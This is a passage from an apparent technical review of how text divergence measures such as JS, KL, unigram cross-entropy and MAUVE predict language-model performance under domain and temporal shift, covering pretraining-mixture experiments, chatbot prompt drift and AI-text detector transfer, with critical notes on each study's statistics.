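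### Choosing a source model among 58 domains

Divergences can also help choose which existing dataset to train on. Pugantsov and McCreadie (2023), in *Divergence-Based Domain Transferability for Zero-Shot Classification*, studied this with 42 categories of Amazon reviews and 16 of Yelp reviews. They trained a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, twice for each category, once on 1,000 reviews and once on 25,000. Testing each model on the other 57 categories gave 6,612 scores.

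JS between word frequencies had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the score for the smaller training sets and −0.59 for the larger ones. The sum of absolute differences in word frequency, which is twice the total variation distance, had a slightly stronger correlation for the larger sets, at −0.62.

They then combined divergences with statistics on single domains, such as entropy, in a regression built from decision trees. For each target, they trained the regression on results from other targets, then used it to rank the possible source models. The full combination gave the best rankings. With 1,000 training reviews, the single-domain statistics alone ranked the models better than the divergences alone.

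Training source models in the predicted order reached the best available score in about 40% less time than training and testing every candidate, even including the time spent computing the statistics. This comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the divergences. The search could also improve the score only slightly, because the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by only about 0.03 between its worst and best results. An operator would still need some target labels to recognise the best model after training it.

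### Forecasting the quality of summaries

Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025), in *DA-Pred*, forecast how well Llama 3.1 8B would summarise text from a new domain. They predicted the change in a weighted average of several quality scores, some of which GPT-4o-mini assigned. They built 392 examples from 14 datasets in six domains, including medicine, law and news, by pairing datasets and by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

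A regression with all the features had an R² of 0.92. R² was 0.41 with only the features based on word sequences, which include KL divergence, vocabulary overlap and the source's ROUGE scores (which count word sequences shared with a reference summary). Automatic selection most often chose the coherence, consistency and relevance of the model's summaries in the source domain. KL divergence was not among the eight features chosen most often in either version.

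The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The source score is part of the change being predicted, so if source and target scores had equal spread, it would give an R² of 0.5 even if they were unrelated. The paper describes ordinary five-fold cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping all pairs from a dataset in the same fold. If they were split, the regression was trained on other pairs that included the supposedly new domain.

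The published errors are also hard to reconcile. The regression with all features has a mean absolute error of 0.03 but a root mean square error of 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both figures can be right only if nearly all forecasts were exact and a few missed by about 1.

Afzal and colleagues also tested the method on four newly collected sets of documents. Its forecasts were close to human raters' average judgements, for example −0.86 against −0.90 for medical research and −0.23 against −0.30 for legal cases. This test is more convincing than the cross-validation, but it covers only four domains and 25 rated samples, and the correlation between raters was 0.4.

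### Predicting a model's errors

Rammouz and colleagues trained each error predictor on a classifier's right and wrong answers in one domain. They then ranked the other domains by the number of errors the predictor expected in each. The table gives the average rank correlation between these rankings and true accuracy.

| Method | 15 US cities, offensive tweets | 15 Amazon categories, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
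| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its own labels | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Baseline: "semantic drift" | 0.04 | 0.30 |

All five neural error predictors beat both baselines on the cities, but only Llama and the linear model did on the product categories. The other four predictors, including Gemma, had correlations below zero there, so an operator who chose Gemma for its results on the cities would have had no useful predictions for the products.

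The error predictors' accuracy on individual texts was a poor guide to how well they ranked domains. On the city data, the linear model was the most accurate of those reported, at 82.5%, but it ranked the cities badly. The classifiers were right about 81% of the time on this data, so an error predictor that never predicted an error would also be about 81% accurate, but it would give every city the same score.

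The "semantic drift" baseline embeds the name of the predicted label, such as "offensive", and finds its similarity to the closest name on the list of possible labels. Any valid prediction is already on that list, so the published formula always gives the maximum similarity. The paper's description also mentions reference labels, which would not be available for a new domain. Because the baseline doesn't compare training text with test text, its results provide almost no evidence about JS or PAD. Neither results table includes a divergence between training and test text, so the study doesn't show whether error predictors rank domains better than JS or PAD.

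### Forecasts for new models

Lines fitted to one model may not apply to its successor. Pham and colleagues addressed this by training a small neural network on results from many reference models. Its inputs are three distances between the embeddings of a model's training data and those of the target data. For a new model, they use its results on labelled data to adjust only a short list of numbers.

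For five open models, the forecasts of accuracy on database queries were off by 3.7 points on average. A simpler method used the same distances to find the most similar labelled datasets and averaged the model's scores on them, and it was off by about 10 points. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the average error was between 4.5 and 4.9 points. These models' internal layers are not available, so the embeddings came from a separate model. The method relies on a synthetic collection of 3.4 million labelled examples. Building such a collection is practical for database queries, because a program can run a query and check its result, but it would be much harder for summaries or advice.

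*Operadic consistency* (2026) tests a related method, which computes a score from a model's own answers to multi-step questions. After calibration on other models, the method predicted a new model's accuracy to within 3 points on average. Calibration requires the other models' true accuracies on the same dataset, so the method can predict a new model's accuracy on that dataset but not on new text.

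Forecasts can also overestimate performance when a shift involves something unmeasured. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an estimate that adjusted only for observed differences between two sets of mathematics problems. The estimate was too high even when the new problems differed only in surface details such as their numbers, and by more when they required different reasoning.

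### What each method requires

Computing KL and JS divergences from word counts requires only the two collections of text, but converting them into a forecast of the drop in points also requires labelled results from other domains. The other methods have further requirements.

| Method | What it needs that a word-count divergence does not |
|---|---|
| PAD* | The task model's hidden layer and a new classifier for each transfer |
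| RCA | A new task model trained on each target |
| DoC and ATC | The task model's output probabilities and its accuracy on the source |
| Agreement between models | Answers from several models for the same task |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift | A record of which source texts the model got right, a part-of-speech tagger and an embedding model |
| DA-Pred | Quality scores for the model's summaries in the source domain |
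| Error prediction | A record of the model's right and wrong answers in one domain, and a second model to read every target text |
| Regression across models | Results from many reference models, and labelled data for each new model |

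## Controlled experiments that vary the training text

In the correlation studies and prediction tests, researchers used existing domains. Book reviews and tweets differ in vocabulary, but also in length, difficulty and their annotators' habits, and any of these could produce a correlation between divergence and performance. In a controlled experiment, the researcher trains several models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens, changes only the training text, and tests every model on the same target.

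Every model is tested on the same questions, so differences between scores cannot come from the difficulty of the test, and a measure that ranks the scores correctly also ranks the drops on the target correctly. When the target is fixed, unigram cross-entropy (UCE) ranks the training texts in the same order as KL(Q‖P).

The main drawback of these experiments is the amount of computing they require, which limits most of them to small models and few runs. Chance also affects the scores. *DataDecide* (2025) describes 1,050 models trained on 25 mixtures of text at 14 sizes, with three random seeds each. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was up to 2 points for some mixtures. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two single runs can therefore be due to chance.

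### Four web collections and ten benchmarks

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens, respectively. They used FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4 at every model size, and OpenWebText, a much smaller dataset, only for the smallest model. They tested the models on ten benchmarks without worked examples (zero-shot). On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the testing software counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

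The table gives UCE in bits, followed by accuracy, for six of the benchmarks and the largest models.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19; 73.7% | 11.55; 70.2% | 11.65; 60.8% |
| SciQ (science) | 11.47; 90.8% | 11.86; 89.7% | 12.03; 83.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 11.36; 25.2% | 11.41; 24.6% | 11.52; 23.8% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 11.21; 46.6% | 11.06; 48.5% | 11.04; 49.0% |
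| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 11.62; 75.1% | 11.49; 75.9% | 11.39; 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41; 49.4% | 11.10; 52.8% | 11.24; 50.9% |

In every row, the collection with the lower UCE produced the better model, and the same was true on the other four benchmarks. The general quality of the text cannot explain this pattern, because FineWeb-Edu was the best training text for science questions and the worst for HellaSwag.

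The ten benchmarks produced only three different rankings of the collections, however, and five of them produced the same one, so they are not ten independent tests. The chance of getting all three rankings right by random guessing is 1 in 216, so doing so is still good evidence for a measure. MMLU adds almost nothing because its scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

One exception occurred among the smallest models, where OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE than C4 on SWAG, but the model trained on it scored about a point lower. Kim and colleagues also trained 16 of these models on different random samples of the four collections. Samples of the same collection had nearly the same UCE and led to similar accuracies. This confirms that the differences between collections are repeatable, but the 16 runs cover only four kinds of text.

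UCE was much better at ranking the collections than at predicting the size of the gaps between them. On ARC-Easy, moving from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM raised UCE by 0.35 bits and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Moving from DCLM to C4 raised UCE by only 0.10 bits but lowered accuracy by 9.4 points. Accuracy therefore fell by about 10 points per bit in the first case and 93 in the second.

UCE values also cannot be compared between benchmarks. SciQ had the highest UCE in the table for both DCLM and C4, yet models trained on those collections scored higher on SciQ than on any other benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that the entropy of a benchmark's own word distribution varied by 1.86 bits across benchmarks, far more than any one benchmark's UCE varied between collections.

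All the collections contained nearly every benchmark word, so they differed mainly in how often they used those words. But they also differed in other ways. For example, FineWeb-Edu's educational pages may explain the answers to science questions as well as use their vocabulary. Kim and colleagues therefore describe this part of their evidence as an association.

### UCE compared with other word-based measures

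Kim and colleagues checked whether four other measures could reproduce the accuracy rankings of the three larger collections on nine benchmarks.

| Measure | Rankings reproduced, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| UCE | 9 |
| Bigram cross-entropy | 7 |
| Cosine similarity of word frequencies | 7 |
| Perplexity under a model of the benchmark text | 7 |
| Cosine similarity with extra weight for words found in few documents | 1 |

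Cosine similarity treats each list of frequencies as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. The perplexity measure fits a simple model of three-word sequences to the benchmark, then tests how well that model predicts the training text, which is the reverse of the usual direction.

A lead of nine to seven is weak evidence that UCE is better. Bigram cross-entropy missed only the rankings for MMLU, where the models were close to guessing, and HellaSwag, where C4 led DCLM by only half a point. The comparison does not include JS divergence between each collection and each benchmark, so it doesn't show whether a directed measure works better here than a symmetric one.

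### Changing UCE within one collection

To separate word frequencies from other differences between collections, Kim and colleagues built a filter that lowers UCE within a single collection:

1. Pool the text of seven target benchmarks and compute its word frequencies, Q.
2. Compute the UCE of Q under the collection's word frequencies.
3. For each document, calculate what the UCE would be without it.
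4. Discard the documents whose removal would lower UCE the most.

They kept between 20% and 80% of the documents and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The results below are averages over the training seeds. "Other" is the average accuracy on four benchmarks that the filter did not target.

| Documents kept | DCLM: UCE | Target | Other | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | Target | Other |
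|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 | 58.9% | 46.6% | 11.245 | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| 80% | 10.929 | 61.0% | 46.0% | 11.069 | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| 60% | 10.871 | 61.9% | 47.3% | 10.997 | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| 40% | 10.836 | 62.2% | 46.3% | 10.944 | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 10.801 | 62.5% | 46.2% | 10.883 | 61.9% | 43.4% |

On DCLM, the correlation between UCE and target accuracy was −0.997, and target accuracy rose by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. Accuracy on the other benchmarks had no such trend. On FineWeb-Edu, target accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, and the correlation calculated from the published averages is −0.97.

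The correlation of −0.997 is limited evidence because it comes from five data points that span only 0.27 bits and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. Much of it also comes from the contrast between the unfiltered collection and the rest. Without the unfiltered collections, the slopes fall to about 12 percentage points per bit on DCLM and 4 on FineWeb-Edu.

A line fitted to one collection also fits the other poorly. Unfiltered DCLM and the 80% selection from FineWeb-Edu had almost the same UCE, but the FineWeb-Edu model scored 2.2 points higher. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps to how they pooled the benchmarks. HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of the words in Q but only two of the seven scores in the average. When Kim and colleagues measured UCE against each benchmark separately, the model trained on the unfiltered collection with the lower UCE scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks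 and tied on SciQ.

To test whether the filter worked simply by removing poor documents, Kim and colleagues aimed it at three other benchmarks and trained models with 3.33 billion parameters. On DCLM, the retargeted filter raised accuracy on the new targets by 1.2 points compared with random selection and lowered accuracy on the original seven by 1.7 points. The original filter had raised accuracy on those seven by 3.3 points. Removing poor documents should have helped both groups of benchmarks, so much of the effect seems to depend on the target. But the original filter also raised accuracy on the three other benchmarks by about a point, so some of its benefit was more general.

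### Different accuracy at the same UCE

Comparisons with other ways of selecting documents show that UCE captures only part of what makes training text useful. Kim and colleagues tested DSIR, which scores documents by hashed counts of words and word pairs, and BETR, which uses embeddings. On DCLM, both methods selected text with a UCE of 11.08 bits, compared with 11.17 for random selection and 10.92 for the UCE filter. Yet the smaller model scored 59.9% on the target benchmarks with DSIR and 63.0% with BETR, slightly above the 62.5% it scored with the UCE filter.

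DSIR tends to select short documents, which may explain part of the gap. When Kim and colleagues corrected for length in a single run, DSIR reached 62.9%. They also tested a filter based on three-word sequences. It lowered UCE by only two-thirds as much as the ordinary filter, but the model's target accuracy was the same.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced BETR, a method for selecting pretraining documents, and tested it in a project that trained more than 500 models. BETR ranks a sample of web documents by how closely each resembles an individual benchmark question, then trains a classifier to recognise the top 10%. In one experiment, models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on documents selected for a single benchmark. The model trained on documents selected for MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 15.6% on WebQuestions, a test of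 factual knowledge, while the model trained on documents selected for WebQuestions scored 28.1% on MMLU and 27.6% on WebQuestions.

A simpler version of the method used a classifier that separated benchmark questions from web text and was right 99.5% of the time, which corresponds to a PAD of 1.98 for samples of equal size. But training on the documents it selected gave an average accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 62.3% for BETR, whose classifier was right only about 76% of the time. Nearly every web page is easy to distinguish from a benchmark question, so the first classifier could tell them apart without learning which pages would help a model answer one.

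### Contamination with benchmark questions

If a collection contains benchmark questions, it will have a lower UCE, and models trained on it may also have memorized the answers. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million documents from each collection for 13-word sequences that also occur in a benchmark. For nine of the 12 benchmarks they checked, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched in any collection. The share reached 11% for BoolQ, 5% for SciQ and 1.4% for MMLU, all in FineWeb-Edu. They could not rule out that contamination contributed to FineWeb-Edu's lead on SciQ and MMLU.

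They then removed every matching document from DCLM, 0.13% of the total, repeated the selection and trained new models. The UCE filter's advantage over random selection fell from 4.13 points to 3.40, a change within the noise between runs. Exact copies therefore do not explain most of the gain, although a search for exact sequences would miss reworded questions.

### Where the relation with UCE fails

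UCE did not predict accuracy on a test of English grammar. Grammar depends on word order, which UCE ignores. DCLM had the lowest UCE on this test (12.42 bits), but the model trained on it scored 61.0%, while models trained on C4 (12.66 bits) and FineWeb-Edu (12.87 bits) scored 80.5% and 80.9%.

On a test of arithmetic problems, the collections had almost the same UCE and every model scored close to chance, so the results are little evidence for or against a link between UCE and scores. Kim and colleagues also compared five languages on a test of everyday reasoning, and French had both the lowest UCE and the lowest score. This comparison is harder to interpret because each language is a different target with its own entropy.

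The results apply mainly to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to be assistants. The scoring method also makes a link with word frequencies more likely, because a model trained to predict text tends to give common words higher probabilities. An assistant that reasons at length and writes its own answer may depend much less on word frequencies. Kim and colleagues say this needs a separate study.

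They did test the filter in the later pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. A model trained on 200 billion tokens, including filtered web text, scored 74.3% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% for one trained on about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the models scored 48.8% and 48.6%, respectively. But they did not compare the filtered text with randomly selected web text, so something other than the filter may explain these results.

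### Pooling several targets

Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, trained small GPT-2 models on medical abstracts, patent descriptions or both. They used Task2Vec embeddings to measure how closely each training set resembled several test sets. Similarity accounted for 80% of the variation in loss (r² = 0.8).

Although the researchers controlled the training text, this correlation combines test sets that differ in difficulty, so it lacks the main advantage of a fixed test set. The loss was about 2.9 higher for the least similar pair, a medical model tested on film subtitles, than for the most similar pair, a patent model tested on patents. Part of that gap could exist because subtitles are harder to predict than patents, whatever the training text.

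### A closer mixture can do worse

In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) trained models to write programs. General Python code made up 70% of every training mixture. The other 30% came from artificial exercises, such as tracking changing values, and from OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming instructions and solutions. Rubin considered OpenCodeInstruct the closest to the target, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. After pretraining, every model received the same fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct.

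| OpenCodeInstruct's share of the varied text | Problems solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 19.5% |

Performance rose as the training text became more like the target, then fell when the text contained no exercises. The exercises may teach general operations that the instructions do not. Fine-tuning also used OpenCodeInstruct, so including more of it in pretraining may have added little.

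The final drop is only five problems, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Rubin also judged closeness by the kind of text rather than by computing a divergence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the lowest divergence always gives the best model.

### Gains from adding domain text

Some experiments measure how much a model improves when researchers add domain text before fine-tuning. The improvement is an indirect sign of mismatch, not a performance drop. It indicates mismatch because adding chemistry text, for example, should help more if the original training text contains almost no chemistry.

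Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, mixed one of five kinds of text into the later part of pretraining on C4. They then fine-tuned the models on one of four datasets and measured the loss. For each pair of added text and fine-tuning dataset, they used token frequencies to calculate how much closer the added text was to the fine-tuning data than C4 was. For models with 70 million parameters, this difference in closeness had a correlation of 0.869 with the improvement in loss, and the correlation was weaker for larger models.

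Most of the 20 pairs showed almost no improvement. For the model with 1 billion parameters, adding code lowered the loss on code from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. No other combination changed the loss by more than 0.02. The frequencies therefore identified the obvious matches, but these results provide little evidence that frequencies can rank the other pairs. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between similarity and gains, in this case gains in representation quality.

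In 2026, researchers compared several standard divergences in the same way. They pretrained some models on general text alone and others on general text with a small share of domain text mixed in, then fine-tuned both on the domain. If L₀ is the final domain loss without the early domain text and L₁ is the loss with it, the gain is

gain = 100 × (L₀ − L₁) / L₀

They compared the training and test text using MAUVE, Jensen-Shannon divergence over unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, and a classifier two-sample test on sentence embeddings. They reported the classifier's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

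The first experiment used English-to-Japanese translation as the domain. The researchers varied the share of Japanese in the general text in six steps, from none to 10%. The gain was about 2% when the general text contained 10% Japanese and about 5% when it contained 0.1% or less. All five measures correlated with the gain in the expected direction, with absolute correlations above 0.85.

The second experiment compared ordinary web text with three natural domains. Adding domain text early produced gains of 2.0% for music (much of it in a written notation), 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry.

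| Measure | Correlation expected | Varying the share of Japanese | Three natural domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS, unigram to trigram | Positive | Above 0.85 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| MAUVE | Negative | Below −0.85 | −0.23 |
| Classifier two-sample test | Positive | 0.90 | −0.98 |

The classifier test ranked the three domains in the reverse order of their gains. Music had the largest gain but was the easiest to confuse with web text. Its AUC was still 0.988, so all three domains scored between 0.988 and 1. The researchers suggest that the sentence encoder captured superficial similarities, such as ordinary keyboard characters and regular patterns, but not how different the content was.

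Only the domain loss after fine-tuning, L₀, ranked the three gains correctly. Measuring L₀ requires a trained model, so it is not a low-compute substitute for a divergence. L₀ also appears in the formula for the gain, so the two are not independent.

Three points are too few to judge any of these measures. Three pairs of values from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will have a correlation of at least 0.98 in absolute value about 13% of the time. A correlation would have to reach 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. The correct ranking from L₀ is also weak evidence. If six measures each ranked three domains independently at random, at least one ranking would be correct about two times in three.

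The ranking also depends on how one measures the benefit. The researchers calculated the share of the gap between a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model that the early domain text could close. By that measure, proofs came first at 133%, followed by music at 81% and chemistry at 23%.

### Why the measures agree in one experiment and not the other

If a researcher replaces a share s of the training text P with text from the target Q, the total variation distance between the training text and Q falls to exactly (1 − s) times its original value, and the KL and JS divergences fall to at most (1 − s) times theirs. All three fall as s rises because the replacement only moves the training text closer to Q. If the model also improves steadily as s rises, every measure will correlate strongly with the improvement, including measures that would be poor at comparing unrelated domains.

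Adding Japanese web text is a similar case, since translation data contain many of the same words. If half the words in the translation data are Japanese and the texts don't otherwise differ, JS is 0.311 bits when the general text contains no Japanese, 0.306 at 0.1%, 0.279 at 1% and 0.147 at 10%. The gain also changed little below 0.1%, so the high correlations probably depend mostly on the two mixtures with the most Japanese.

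Domains unlike web text can differ from it in several ways at once, and each divergence measure weights these differences differently. In one domain, for example, half the words might be new and scattered at random among familiar phrases. Another might contain only familiar words at their usual frequencies, but in orders that never occur in the training text.

| JS from the training text, bits | New words | New word order |
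|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.311 | 0 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.717 | 1 |

The first domain is further from the training text when divergence is calculated over single words, but the second is further when it is calculated over three-word sequences. Both calculations are correct. Which domain is harder for a model depends on how much the model relies on vocabulary and on word order, which neither divergence measures.

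The gain also depends on how much domain text is available. With 300 million tokens of music, early exposure kept helping as pretraining continued. With 3 million or 30 million, long training runs repeated the same text so many times that the benefit shrank and could become a loss. The kind of music and the web text were the same in all three cases.

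## Observations of changing user prompts and changing text over time

Unlike controlled experiments, records of real use show how far and how fast text changes without researchers' intervention. They also show which changes happen together, but the effects of those changes are hard to separate.

### Prompts sent to a chatbot

Seegmiller and Preum studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users got free access in exchange for sharing their data. The researchers took the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, and divided them in three ways:

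- **Time:** 12 periods of equal size, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
- **Region:** nine places, including Tokyo, Paris and California.

The study used 192 settings, each pairing a source with a target, such as prompts from Tokyo and prompts from California. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned for each of 27 sources, producing 81 models. "Oracle" models were fine-tuned on prompts matching each target, excluding the test prompts. In each setting, the source model and the oracle answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

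| Shift | MAUVE | Source model loses | Source model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

A lower MAUVE score means a larger shift.

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the source models lost, not a 73% fall in quality. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. With 16% ties, a model as good as the oracle would lose about 42% of comparisons, so the source models' 44% loss rate over time is a small disadvantage. Excluding ties, the source models lost 54% of comparisons over time, 98% between user groups and 99% between regions.

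On average, the measured shift and the loss rate both rose as the time between source and target grew. But the loss rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points across settings, roughly what chance alone would produce with 100 test prompts, so the real effect of a longer gap was probably only a few points.

Across the three kinds of shift, a larger measured shift did not always come with a higher loss rate. Shifts between user groups were the smallest by measurement, but their loss rate was about twice that of shifts over time. Loss rates also differed when MAUVE was the same. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, equal to the average for shifts over time, but the models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts.

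Seegmiller and Preum also used perplexity, a count of shared word sequences, and a score for how typical the target prompts are of the source. None of these fixed the order, since all three also put user groups closest to the source and regions furthest away. Perplexity changed little with the shift, averaging 0.0075 for user groups, 0.0086 for random samples and 0.0100 for time. (True perplexity can't be below 1, so these values must be on another scale.) The researchers suggest that the models' vast pretraining data made the new prompts less surprising. Their appendix lists KL and JS as options, but the paper reports no results for either.

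### Why the loss rates are hard to compare

Part of the gap between time and the other shifts comes from how the researchers built the oracles. For shifts over time, they trained the oracle on a random sample of prompts from all months up to and including the target. If the source is months 0 to 2 and the target is month 5, half of the oracle's training prompts come from the source months and only a sixth from the target month. For shifts across user groups and regions, all of the oracle's training prompts come from the target. The oracle therefore has a smaller advantage for shifts over time, whatever the MAUVE score.

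Repeated templates may also favour the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users often sent the same template with different details filled in. They kept only unique prompts, but variants of a template would pass that filter, so the training data for a group's oracle could include prompts almost identical to the test prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat, and keeps at most five from any set with the same first 100 characters.

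GPT-4o judged every answer, so its biases affect all the loss rates. It was told to ignore the order and length of the answers, but the paper doesn't mention repeating comparisons with the order reversed. A preference for one position would not explain why the oracle won narrowly in the comparisons over time and almost always in the others, but a preference for a style the oracle learned from matching data might. Losing 98% of decided comparisons is surprising for models with the same base and training procedure, so human ratings of a sample would be a valuable check.

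### New users and changing habits

Prompts can change over time because people change their habits or because different people start using the service. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated these causes by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Over that period, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all tasks, while text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the overall trend came from new users with different habits.

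Drift over time is therefore partly a shift between user groups. If a model is failing mainly with newcomers, newer prompts from long-standing users may be of little help to its operator.

WildChat also seems to overrepresent heavy users, so loss rates measured on it may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine types of task and computed JS between the resulting distributions. The JS between WildChat and Copilot's least active users was 0.34, compared with 0.26 for its most active users. For 30 subject areas, the values were 0.28 and 0.19. These values compare categories, so they are not comparable with JS on word frequencies.

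Differences between regions also have several causes. Seegmiller and Preum kept only prompts classified as English, yet one of their examples from Paris is in French. Both of their examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, so a few prolific users may supply much of a region's text. The answers may also have changed over time, along with the prompts. Several OpenAI models wrote the responses used for training, and if newer models wrote more of the later ones, the oracle was trained on better answers.

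### Language models tested on later text

Dated news and scientific abstracts cover a longer period than chatbot logs. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models with 287 million parameters on text published up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The table gives perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per word.

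| Test text | Comparison model | Older model | Increase | Comparison model's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

The increases correspond to 0.09, 0.11 and 0.21 bits per word. They were larger where more of the comparison model's text came from the test period, so the differences between the rows don't necessarily mean that CustomNews changed fastest. Within each collection, the gap widened as the test text got later. A model with 60% more parameters had a lower perplexity overall, but its performance declined at the same rate.

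Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words in the WMT news that were new or at least five times as frequent as in the training text, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 overall. Perplexity was 695 when a word first appeared in an article but only 76 at the second appearance, if the first was still in the model's memory. A word-frequency divergence counts both appearances equally, although the model has partly adapted by the second.

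The harm also depended on the task. Models trained on news through 2008 and through 2009 both scored 0.47 F1 on questions about articles from 2009, because the articles were in the input. When models were asked without an article who held a government post in 2019, they were much less accurate if their training text was older. Accuracy can still fall when the passage is supplied. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) found that reading accuracy fell as edited passages became less similar to earlier versions that the models had probably seen in pretraining.

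Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) applied a similar design to a range of tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They fixed the test period, varied the training period and kept the training sets roughly equal in size, so the design measures the target drop.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured both drift and loss in three web collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. The distance from the 2013 text grew almost every year, whether they compared word types, subject areas or average embeddings. They then trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. The performance drop, measured by loss, was smallest between neighbouring years and grew steadily with the gap.

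For the same pair of years, performance dropped more when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than the reverse. This is probably because later text still discusses past events, while earlier text can't discuss future ones. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions, so it doesn't capture this difference, which matters because deployed models are used on text newer than their training data.

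The subject areas changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began covering a wider range of sites. Some of the measured drift therefore reflects changes in how the text was collected rather than in how people write. Drift and loss also both grow with the number of years between the training and test text, so they would correlate even if the divergence added no information beyond the dates.

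### A case where JS adds to the calendar

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested whether JS tracks performance after accounting for the time gap. They had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the same 4,000 scientific abstracts. For each model, they trained a detector to distinguish its rewrites from the originals and set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. They then tested every detector on every model's rewrites.

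Across the 253 pairs of models, JS between the rewrites' word frequencies had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the detection rate, averaged over both directions. The correlation was −0.87 from earlier to later models and −0.80 from later to earlier ones. It was still −0.79 after adjusting for the time between releases. A Mantel test gave no sign that the result was due to chance.

The time between model releases alone predicted drops in detection poorly. A detector trained only on rewrites by Qwen2.5 (2024) still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8 (2026). When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on all of a company's earlier models, detection stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 new releases. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although detectors trained on those models' own rewrites caught at least 97%. These two releases also had the highest JS from their nearest predecessor.

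This is the strongest evidence from changing text that JS can flag a large drop, but the task suits JS unusually well. Differences in subject hardly affected JS because all the models rewrote the same abstracts, and detectors rely heavily on word choice. With fewer abstracts, the correlation was −0.81 for the original prompt and −0.66 and −0.73 for two other rewriting prompts.

JS also saves little work here. Computing it requires a sample of the new model's rewrites, all known to be machine-written, so an operator could run the detector on that sample and measure how many it catches. The commercial detector Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, so a large change between successive models doesn't affect every detector.

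### Drops without a visible shift, and shifts without a drop

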